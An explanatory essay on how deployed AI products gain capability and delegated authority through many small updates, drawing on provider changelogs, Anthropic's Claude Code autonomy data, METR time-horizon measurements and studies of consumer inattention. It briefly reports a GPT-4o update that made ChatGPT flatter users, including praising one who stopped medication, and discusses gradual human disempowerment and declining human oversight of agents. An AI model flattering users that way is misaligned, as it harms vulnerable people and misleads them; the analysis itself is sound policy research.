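# How incremental capability increases in deployed AI escape the notice of users and regulators

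## How AI products change after release

An AI product such as a chatbot or coding assistant usually runs on its maker's computers, and customers use it over the internet, so the maker can change it at any time without customers installing anything. Some changes come with a launch event, but most are small, such as a retrained model under an old name, a link to a calendar, or a setting that is now on by default. After a year or two of these changes, the product may be able and permitted to do far more than when a customer signed up or an official last examined it. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers approach this growth differently, but they all ask who notices it and who agreed to it.

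An *update* is any change a provider makes to a deployed AI system, whether to the model or to the system's instructions, tools, filters, permissions or defaults. The definition is broad because providers often change other parts of the system without changing the model.

### What a deployed system consists of

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce a likely continuation of a text. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), an audit of what nine providers disclose about their updates, divides a deployed system into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. In the model layer, the provider can train the weights further, replace the model with a smaller one that imitates it, or store the weights at lower precision to save money, and any of these changes can alter the chatbot's answers.

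The system layer consists of the components around the model. Before every conversation, the provider inserts a system prompt, a text that users normally do not see, with instructions about such things as tone, forbidden subjects and available tools. The provider can change these instructions by editing a page of prose. Filters, often small models themselves, screen requests and answers and block some of them. Customers who use OpenAI's GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud get a default content filter that OpenAI's own developer service does not apply, so the same model behaves differently depending on where they bought it.

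Tools let a model's output trigger actions in other software, such as searching the web, sending an email or running a command. A new tool can turn a system that drafts letters into one that sends them without any change to the model's weights. Routing software chooses which model and server handle each request, and faults in it can also change the product. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, even though customers' software kept sending them to the same address.

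People reach the model through the surface layer, which consists of the app, the website, and the API (application programming interface), the channel other companies' software uses to send it requests. A provider's chatbot and its API can run different versions with different prompts and filters. Some changes at this layer don't show on the screen. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), in April 2026 the company replaced the model that ChatGPT switches to when a user reaches the usage limit for the standard one. This fallback model does not appear in the menu where users pick models.

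AI products can also change through the information they store. Many assistants now keep notes on past conversations and use them in later ones. *Context Scaling* (2026), a technical paper on such systems, warns that accumulated memories can shift how readily a system refuses or defers to a user after the model has passed its safety evaluation, even if its weights stay the same. It therefore calls for version records of memories as well as of models. In June 2026, OpenAI switched ChatGPT to memories that update automatically, first for paying subscribers in the United States, and doubled their memory capacity.

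### Names that move and names that stay

A developer using a model through an API specifies it by name in their code. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time. Others refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's "gpt-5", for example, names a product line, while "gpt-5-2025-08-07" names a snapshot. Providers explain the difference in their documentation. Abraham and Bucknall quote Anthropic as saying that its aliases "update over time" and Google as saying that its alias "always points to the latest stable model".

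The Chinese company DeepSeek is an unusually well-documented case. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades of the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025. It lists an eleventh change in April 2026, when the company announced that it would retire the name three months later.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Improvement that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
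| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions: 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH test): 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger with the separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500 test): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | No figures in the entry |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME): 39.6% to 59.4% |
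| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Better use of tools and work on multi-step tasks |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Fewer language mix-ups, better coding and search |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No figures in the entry |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No figures in the entry |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | No figures in the entry |

None of these was a *silent update*, which is an update that changes behaviour without a public disclosure tied to a named version and date. DeepSeek published the version and date each time. But a business that had put "deepseek-chat" in its code in May 2024 would have received every new model without reading any of the entries. Readers also cannot add up the gains in the table to measure the total improvement from the first model to the last, because DeepSeek compared each version with the one just before it, on tests that changed from entry to entry.

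The model behind a name can change even when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek introduced "deepseek-v4-flash" in April 2026 and replaced the preview model behind it with a retrained one on 31 July. On 10 September it retired that model and redirected requests for the name to V4.1 Flash. The company said the redirection was temporary and was for compatibility. Without it, customers' software would have failed. The new model could interpret images, which the old one could not. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in software, the score DeepSeek reported rose from 76.7 in July to 88.1 in September. Developers who use the newer name "deepseek-flash" get the latest version, and the company switched that name to a newer model on 17 October.

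A true snapshot protects a developer from this kind of change, but only in the model itself. Providers can still change the filters and routing around it, and they eventually retire old snapshots. Chatbot users have less choice. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all ChatGPT users on 5 May 2026, paying customers could keep using its predecessor for three months through a settings menu. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.2 models in June, conversations begun with them continued under GPT-5.5.

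### Provider, business, user, regulator

Four parties have a stake in an update, but some see much more of it than others. The *provider*, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, runs the system and decides when to change it, but even the provider does not always foresee the effect. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter people. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, recounts a reported exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

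The *business that builds on the model* pays for API access and sells a product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. Chishti and colleagues point out that with ordinary software components, such a business chooses when to adopt a new version and can test it first. But the provider of a hosted model can change the weights, the safety rules or the servers without asking. Even if a change improves average performance, it can break a product that depends on one narrow behaviour. When Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, one model wrote JavaScript where they wanted Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either would break a program that expects an exact format.

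They also found that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all their tests one day and failed a security check the next. They took this as a hint that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. The hint is weak because the same prompt can produce different code on two runs, and they list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of such shifts. A business that sees a similar failure also cannot tell whether the provider changed anything.

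Someone who uses an AI product through a business that builds on another company's model may not know which provider's model it is, let alone which version. Regulators work largely from documents, such as a safety evaluation of one version on a given date, and need some way to connect them to the system now in service. Trying out the public chatbot is a poor substitute because, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, a regulator cannot reliably infer from it how the provider has configured the API that businesses depend on.

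### Counting the updates

To measure how much AI products change between launches, The Future Society collected 143 entries from the changelogs (dated public lists of changes) of Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. Its researchers sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type against the sources of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that can spread because so many people, public services and other products depend on the same model.

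By this method, 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, through new features, stronger capabilities or wider distribution. Only 4.8% were mainly about safety and security. The 61.1% is best read as the share of updates that widened what a model could do or where people could reach it, because it comes from matching types of update to types of risk, and nobody measured any harm. The organisation, which wants the scrutiny of an update to depend on its type, puts the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones in the same group as Mistral's addition of web search to its chatbot. Neither percentage matches a whole number of updates out of 143, which suggests that the researchers used some other base, perhaps after splitting or dropping entries.

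*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Either way, a customer who judged a model by its launch scores would soon have had an outdated picture of it, especially in mathematics.

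These figures end before any of the models in current use came out, and the pace has probably risen since. The 143 entries average about nine a month across five companies. A later edition of the ChatGPT changelog, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), has 19 items for October 2026 alone, spread over 14 days, for one company's product. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's list also includes items such as a new way to pay in Vietnam. But that month's list also has a new model family in the main chat window, an option for several agents to work on one task in parallel, and a connection that lets ChatGPT change entries in an iCloud calendar.

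### From reading email to paying for things

ChatGPT's access to other companies' software grew in this piecemeal way during 2026. At the start of the year it could read and summarise the contents of a linked Google or Microsoft account but could not change them. On 18 March, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now edit documents, schedule meetings and send mail through Outlook, according to *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* (2026), a brief item on a trade website.

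On 8 June OpenAI let paying users with a linked Gmail or Outlook account send email from inside a ChatGPT conversation on the web. The summary at the top of that day's release notes lists charts, a table of contents, full-screen writing and bug fixes, while email appears only in a bullet point further down. A person still had to approve each message. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes the reviewer opening the draft, reading it and clicking "Allow" before it was sent. Administrators of workplace accounts could choose when ChatGPT must ask permission, according to the 8 June entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) release notes. By default, ChatGPT reads linked apps without asking, but asks before steps that have a real effect outside ChatGPT, could expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. Individual users received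 a similar choice later in June, ranging from "always ask" to asking only before important changes.

On 25 August, OpenAI began offering Plus and Pro subscribers ChatGPT tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. ChatGPT had previously started work when a person asked or on a schedule, but now a stranger's email could also trigger it. That day's release also let ChatGPT use some websites under the user's login and stay signed in for later tasks, with a confirmation before steps such as a payment.

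Then, on 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer, as one of 16 items in that day's release notes. The owner of a dot gives it a goal, links the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. This step reached fewer people than the earlier ones because OpenAI initially limited dots to its more expensive Pro and business plans and excluded Pro subscribers in most of Europe. On 13 November, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, announced a wallet that lets a dot pay for goods and hotel rooms, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each payment, the owner reviews the merchant, items and total, and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan.

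## What capability creep and delegation creep are

In less than a year, ChatGPT went from reading a user's mail to paying for a hotel room. A subscriber could have read OpenAI's announcement of each step, found nothing to object to, and never considered whether they wanted an assistant that does all of it. *Capability creep* is a large increase in what a system can do that builds up over several steps, none of which prompts a decision about the total increase. *Delegation creep* is the same pattern in *delegated authority*, which is what a system may do without a person approving each action. A provider can extend this authority by changing a default, and a user can extend it by telling the software to stop asking for approval.

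Both definitions measure change from the *approved version*, the one a user or regulator last knowingly accepted. The total change is the difference between that version and the one in service today. It is large if that user or regulator, shown all of it at once, would want to decide whether to accept it. A single step is small if they would let it pass when told about it plainly.

Creep therefore doesn't require secrecy. DeepSeek published every upgrade to "deepseek-chat", but its customers could still have ended up with a system they never decided to use. A provider that hides one very large change has made a silent update, and disclosing the change would largely solve the problem, whereas disclosing each small step may do little about creep.

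The same updates can be capability creep for a hospital that bought an AI system but not for the company that built it. The company may have planned two years of updates in advance, and so in effect decided on the total increase in capability, but its customers had no part in that decision.

Capability and authority can grow separately. A coding tool may improve while still asking before every command, or its user may turn off the approval prompts while the model stays the same. But growth in either one changes what the other lets the tool do. Someone who in 2025 let a coding tool run commands without asking gave that permission to a much weaker tool than the one that may have it now.

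### Function creep, drift and disempowerment

Legal scholars and sociologists have long worried about function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. If police began searching a database of road-toll payments for suspects, that would be function creep, even if the data and software stayed the same. The definition assumes that a system has a proper activity. A general-purpose chatbot barely has one, since its maker sells it for almost anything customers want to do. It can become far better at the writing and coding that people bought it for without any change of function.

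"Function creep" is also a pejorative. In Koops's analysis, people use it to point out that a change which looks linear is really a change in kind, and to call for a debate about it. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal rather than exceptional in algorithmic systems, because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. Much the same could be true of capability creep in hosted AI products. But "capability creep" is a neutral term, because the total change may be one that every customer would have welcomed.

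Behavioural drift is a change over time, in any direction, in how a system responds to the same request. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people is an example, since it changed the model's manner more than its abilities. Testers can look for drift by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the answers, but they would miss a new payment tool if none of the prompts called for a payment. Drift can also appear in one update and vanish in the next, whereas creep has to accumulate.

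*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also describes a danger that arrives in increments, but across a whole civilisation. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI replaces workers, income no longer goes mainly to people, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens. Each weakened institution then makes the others harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over society as a result.

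Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI, so delegation creep inside many firms could contribute to that process. But their thesis also covers deliberate delegation, whereas creep covers only cases in which nobody considered the cumulative change. A manager who gives purchasing decisions to an AI system because competitors have done so may know exactly what she is giving up. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed the trend would manage to stop it.

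Creep also depends less on technological progress than gradual disempowerment does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If models stopped improving, providers could keep adding tools and users could keep removing approval steps for years.

### Five cases at the edge

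Suppose a provider launches a much stronger model with a press event and a new name. If a customer hears of it and chooses to adopt it, the change isn't creep, however large, because the customer decided to make it. The new model becomes the approved version against which later changes are measured. Despite the publicity, a business that reaches the model through an alias may miss the change altogether. That is a failure of notice, but it still isn't creep, because it is a single large change.

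Neither definition covers a silent loss of quality, which is called drift. In 2025, for example, routing bugs degraded Claude Sonnet 4, and customers got a worse product under the same name. Drift can still make an earlier delegation more dangerous, because someone who stopped checking a tool's work when it was good may not resume checking after it gets worse.

Either kind of creep can occur without a change to the model. The email feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June raised the system's capability but not its delegated authority, because a person still approved each message. Authority rose only for users who later let ChatGPT request approval less often. A single increase of either kind isn't creep, though repeated increases over a year could be.

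Sometimes a user delegates more to a tool because she has come to trust it, even though nobody has updated it. She reads every command in January, clicks "yes" by reflex in June, and turns off the approval prompts in September. This is delegation creep if she never considers everything the tool may now do. June is hard to classify because her settings are the same as in January and she still formally approves each step. But if approval means that a person has considered the action, she had already stopped approving by then. If she had reviewed the full list of permissions and chosen to keep them all, this would not be delegation creep.

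A change can also widen autonomy while making accidents rarer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces constant requests for approval. The programmer Simon Willison considers it the better solution because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention, though he notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. If he is right, the move to auto mode both reduces accidents and increases delegated authority. A series of such moves that no user weighed as a whole would still be delegation creep, because the definition depends on who decided, not on whether the result is good. A regulator could welcome each move and still want to know how much authority had been delegated in total.

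### How far Claude Code's users let go

The best evidence that delegation grows comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands for a developer, and Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. Anthropic's researchers timed each turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

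The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause and that users were probably also learning to trust the tool with more ambitious work. From mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users changed the mix of turns and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

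Approval habits reflect delegated authority more directly than running times do. By default, Claude Code at the time required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets these patterns as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

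That reading is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a weak measure of how closely users are watching. Users who no longer approve individual steps have few ways to correct the agent except by interrupting it, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even when users interrupt 9% of turns, they let more than nine in ten finish.

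The pattern was somewhat different among Anthropic's staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are per session, not per turn, so they don't contradict the other result. They suggest that people intervene less when the tool fails less, which would be a sensible reason to delegate.

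When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Most of the actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

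The rise in automatic approval may reflect which users reach high session counts rather than changes in individual behavior. The published curve pools accounts by experience and covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the study came out, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start, and more cautious people may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions. Tracking the same people over time would show whether individuals changed.

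Anthropic also could not see what users believed they were agreeing to. Some who deliberately switched on automatic approval may have thought hard about everything Claude could then reach, while others may have wanted the questions to stop. Only the second group fits the definition of delegation creep, and usage logs don't show which group a user belongs to. The data come from one company, and the data on the longest runs and approval habits come from one product whose users mostly write software, where mistakes are unusually easy to test for. Anthropic recommends that policymakers not require a human to approve every action, and it has a commercial interest in this because such a requirement would make its product slower to use.

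### What METR's time horizon measures

For capability, the nearest thing to a running total comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

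p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

Here *a* reflects how strong the model is, and *b* how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. At that point *b*·log *t* equals *a*, so the horizon is e^(*a*/*b*).

A five-hour horizon means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The model usually finishes much faster, so the horizon is not a measure of how long it can work unattended. The success rate also averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from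 people new to the project, who need longer than a regular employee would.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports figures from early in the year of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and about twelve for that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it judged the model to be an advance roughly in line with the trend.

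Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

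The pace of growth is better established than any single horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 on the older set. Those rates are equivalent to roughly seventeenfold and tenfold growth in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

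Growth at either pace would add up to a large increase within a year or two, at least on this kind of task. The size of any one step is harder to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

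*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer, so a small gain in a test score may be a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, nobody can say that a given update was "small" in any absolute sense. The definition of creep still works, because it measures size by what people would want to decide on, which doesn't require equal units. But the size of a step then varies from person to person, and a regulator who wants one threshold for everybody will have to pick it by judgement.

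Test results can also be much better than what users get. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. If a customer hasn't noticed a seventeenfold improvement, the reason may be inattention, or the improvement they received may have been much smaller.

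### Why the growth might escape notice

The argument that large changes in AI products go unnoticed has four premises and a conclusion, each of which faces an obvious objection.

1. Increases in capability and authority come in small steps. Some plainly don't: METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

2. People attend little to small changes that are out of view. But regular users may learn what a tool can do by using it, and a later study by Anthropic put the average time that Claude Code users spend with it at 20 hours a week.

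3. Sellers gain little by pointing the changes out. Yet new abilities are what AI companies have to sell, and they hold launch events to advertise them.

4. Legal duties respond to single changes that are large or harmful. A law can just as well require a review every year, or whenever a system passes a fixed level of ability, however small the last step was.

5. So large totals arise without *notice*, meaning information that reaches people in a form and at a time that lets them act on it, or *consent*, meaning an informed, specific and free agreement that they can later withdraw. Against this, a person who missed every step may still see how far the product has come, and keep it because they like the result.

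The premises about sellers and the law matter because sellers or the law could make up for inattention. If providers regularly told each customer how much a product had changed since that customer last accepted it, overlooking the individual steps would do little harm. A legal duty could make a company send the same message even if it saw no profit in doing so. The argument also depends on the steps being small for the person who overlooks them. A developer who tests every new model may find an update enormous, while someone who uses the same product to tidy up emails sees no difference until they ask it for something harder.

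## Why buyers overlook features that are out of view

Much of the evidence that people neglect what is out of view comes from research on prices. When a shop adds a tax or fee only at the till, economists can measure how customers' behaviour changes once the shelf shows the full price. *Salience* is how strongly a feature draws attention at the moment of choice. *Inattention* means giving a feature less weight than one would if it were in full view. An inattentive shopper may know the tax rate and still leave it out when deciding what to buy.

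### How much of a hidden cost people count

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, put a number on inattention. In most American shops the shelf price leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the register. If x is the quantity customers buy, p the shelf price and t the tax rate, then

log x = A − ε · (log p + θ · log(1 + t))

Here A is a constant, and ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the shelf price rises by 1%. The attention parameter θ (theta) is the fraction of the tax that customers act on. If θ is 1, a tax deters them as much as an equal rise in the shelf price, and if θ is 0, they ignore it.

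One way to estimate θ is to put the tax on the shelf label and watch what happens to sales. Customers who had already allowed for the tax will buy as much as before. If they had all been ignoring it, sales should fall by about ε × t, as they would after a price rise of that size. So

θ = 1 − (fall in sales when the tax becomes visible) / (ε × t)

Researchers can also leave the labels unchanged and compare how strongly sales respond to changes in the tax and in the price. The ratio of the tax response to the price response is θ.

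Chetty and his co-authors tried the first method in a Northern California supermarket in early 2006. For three weeks they added labels with the tax-inclusive price to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same store and at two similar stores nearby. Weekly sales of the labelled products fell by 2.2 units per product category relative to the comparison groups, or 7.6% from a base of 29. The tax was 7.375% and the price elasticity 1.59, so if shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, sales should have fallen by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7%. The actual fall was 65% of that, which makes θ about 0.35, meaning that shoppers had been reacting to a 10% tax as they would to a 3.5% price rise.

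The customers did know about the tax. Three-quarters of the 91 whom the researchers questioned at the store gave the rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable. Sales returned to their old level after the shelf labels reminding customers of the tax came down, which suggests that a single announcement may not keep a change in customers' minds.

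The experiment was small, and some shoppers may have disliked an aisle full of new labels. Chetty and colleagues therefore also used the second method, on American beer consumption from 1970 to 2003. States charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the shelf price, and a sales tax, which is added at the register. An excise increase that raised the price by 1% cut consumption by about 0.84%. A sales tax increase of the same size cut it by about 0.05%, after an adjustment for the many other goods the tax covers. That makes θ 0.06, and the gap remained when the researchers looked at changes over three years. The two estimates of θ, 0.35 and 0.06, are so far apart that it clearly depends on the product and the setting, and neither number can be applied to another market.

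### Tolls and tickets

Electronic tolls show that a cost can rise after it drops out of view. A device in the car lets the toll operator charge the driver's account, so the driver no longer counts out cash. For *E-ZTAX* (2009), Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had adopted electronic payment by 2005, and compared each one with its own past. She estimates that once about 60% of payments were electronic, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone. Operators chose when to adopt the technology, and some may have been planning higher tolls anyway, but Finkelstein examined such explanations and found them unlikely to account for her results.

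She also questioned people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike. Of those who paid electronically, 85% misstated the toll, compared with 31% of those who paid cash. In another survey, of New Jersey residents who often crossed the Hudson River, 83% of the electronic payers who offered a figure got the toll wrong, compared with 40% of the cash payers. This weakens the objection that people who use an AI product every day will learn what it can do, although there is much less to explore in a toll than in a coding agent.

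In Massachusetts, electronic payers who got the toll wrong overestimated it by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. Yet as electronic payment spread, traffic responded less to toll increases. People can believe that a cost is high and still fail to react when it rises. Likewise, someone who overestimates what AI agents can do could fail to notice when their own agent gains access to their calendar.

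*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment, which the ticket-resale website StubHub ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of them saw prices that included StubHub's fee of about 15% from the start, while the other half saw the fee only at checkout. Over ten days, visitors in the second group spent almost 21% more than those in the first. They were 14.1% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent about 5% more than buyers in the first group, partly because they chose better seats. StubHub then switched the whole site to showing the fee only at checkout.

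Showing the fee late raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten earlier visits, compared with about 21% among newcomers. The frequent visitors may have differed in other ways, such as income, so learning from experience may not explain the whole gap.

Many visitors did react when the fee appeared. At the last step before purchase, 18.5% of the late-fee group bought, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price throughout. But StubHub still benefited, because many more people in the late-fee group had picked a ticket in the first place. Blake and colleagues contrast this with a study of a large German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers there also began a purchase and more gave up at the end, but the two effects cancelled out, so demand was the same as with an early surcharge. In some markets, late disclosure can evidently be enough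 to keep a hidden fee from raising demand, provided that buyers see the fee before they commit themselves.

### Contrast with what people remember

These studies measure inattention to particular costs but don't provide a general account of which features people will overlook. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) argue in *Salience* that attention goes automatically to things that contrast with their surroundings, differ from what a person remembers as normal, or are prominent, meaning easy to see or recall. A red jacket stands out among black tuxedos, and the price of bottled water surprises a first-time visitor to an airport. A tax that the cashier adds later is not prominent. In their model, a buyer adds up a product's features but gives the salient ones too much weight and the rest too little.

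How salient a feature is depends on its value, a, and a reference value, r, such as the average among the products on offer. Salience rises as the two move apart, a property called ordering. It falls if both increase by the same amount, which is called diminishing sensitivity. A difference of $5 is more striking between two $10 lunches than between two $1,000 laptops. One simple function with both properties is

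salience = |a − r| / (a + r)

Bordalo and colleagues describe surprise as a contrast between what people perceive and the memories it brings to mind, so their reasoning can also apply to a product and its earlier versions. Suppose an agent can work alone for an hour, and updates lengthen this by 10% every month. A user who compares each version with the previous month's gets a salience of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, every time. After a year the agent can work alone for 3.1 hours, which has a salience of 0.52 when compared with the original hour, about eleven times as high.

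If the steps are equal in size rather than in percentage, each one is less salient than the last. By the same formula, linking a sixth account to an assistant that has five scores 0.09, while linking a twenty-first to one that has twenty scores 0.02, even though the twenty-first might hold the user's savings.

The prediction therefore depends on which version people remember as normal. If that memory updates with each release, no single step stands out, however large the total change. Someone who returns after a year away, or who sees a competitor's product beside their own, has an older or different reference point and may notice the whole change at once. The model doesn't determine how fast memory catches up, which has to be tested in experiments on slow and sudden change.

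Making a feature salient can also cause mistakes. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a smartphone can break and then sells him overpriced insurance. A provider that put a vivid warning on every new permission might scare people away from features that would help them.

### When it makes sense not to look

Checking takes effort, and a person who investigated every change to every product would have time for little else. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a theory in which people choose what to pay attention to by weighing better decisions against the effort of getting information. In a simple version of it, a person decides how closely to track some changing quantity. Her level of attention, ξ (xi), runs from 0, where she ignores the changes, to 1, where she responds to them fully. The best level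 is

ξ = 1 − λ / (2L), or 0 if that is negative

where λ is the cost of attention and L is the loss she should expect from ignoring the changes altogether. In practice ξ works much like θ, since both measure how far behaviour responds to something, but here the person has good reasons for the level she chooses.

Suppose λ is $4 and L is $8, so the best level of attention is 0.75. In this model the loss grows with the square of the size of the changes, so if the changes are typically half as large, L drops to $2 and the best level of attention drops to zero. If a provider makes smaller changes, a customer could therefore be right to stop looking for them entirely.

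Some evidence supports the idea that people adjust their attention in this way. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite an online shopping experiment in which people underreacted less to sales tax after learning that the rate was three times the usual one. They also cite a survey of managers in New Zealand, who had more accurate views of the economy when they faced more competitors or expected to change their prices soon. Anthropic's staff intervened less as Claude became more reliable, which also fits the theory. But the review also describes investors who log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, which looks more like avoiding bad news than a sensible use of time.

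The supermarket shoppers may have been behaving sensibly too. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a good with a price elasticity of 1 loses only about $5 by ignoring a 10% tax. She pays the tax either way, and the $5 is the extra loss from buying more than she would have if she had considered the tax.

But that loss also grows with the square of the tax. If the tax rises from zero by one percentage point a year, ignoring it costs her 5 cents in the first year, 45 cents in the third and $5 in the tenth. If working out the right response takes 20 cents' worth of effort, she is right to ignore the first increase. But if she asks each year only whether the latest percentage point would be worth her trouble on its own, she will always decide it isn't and never look at the total.

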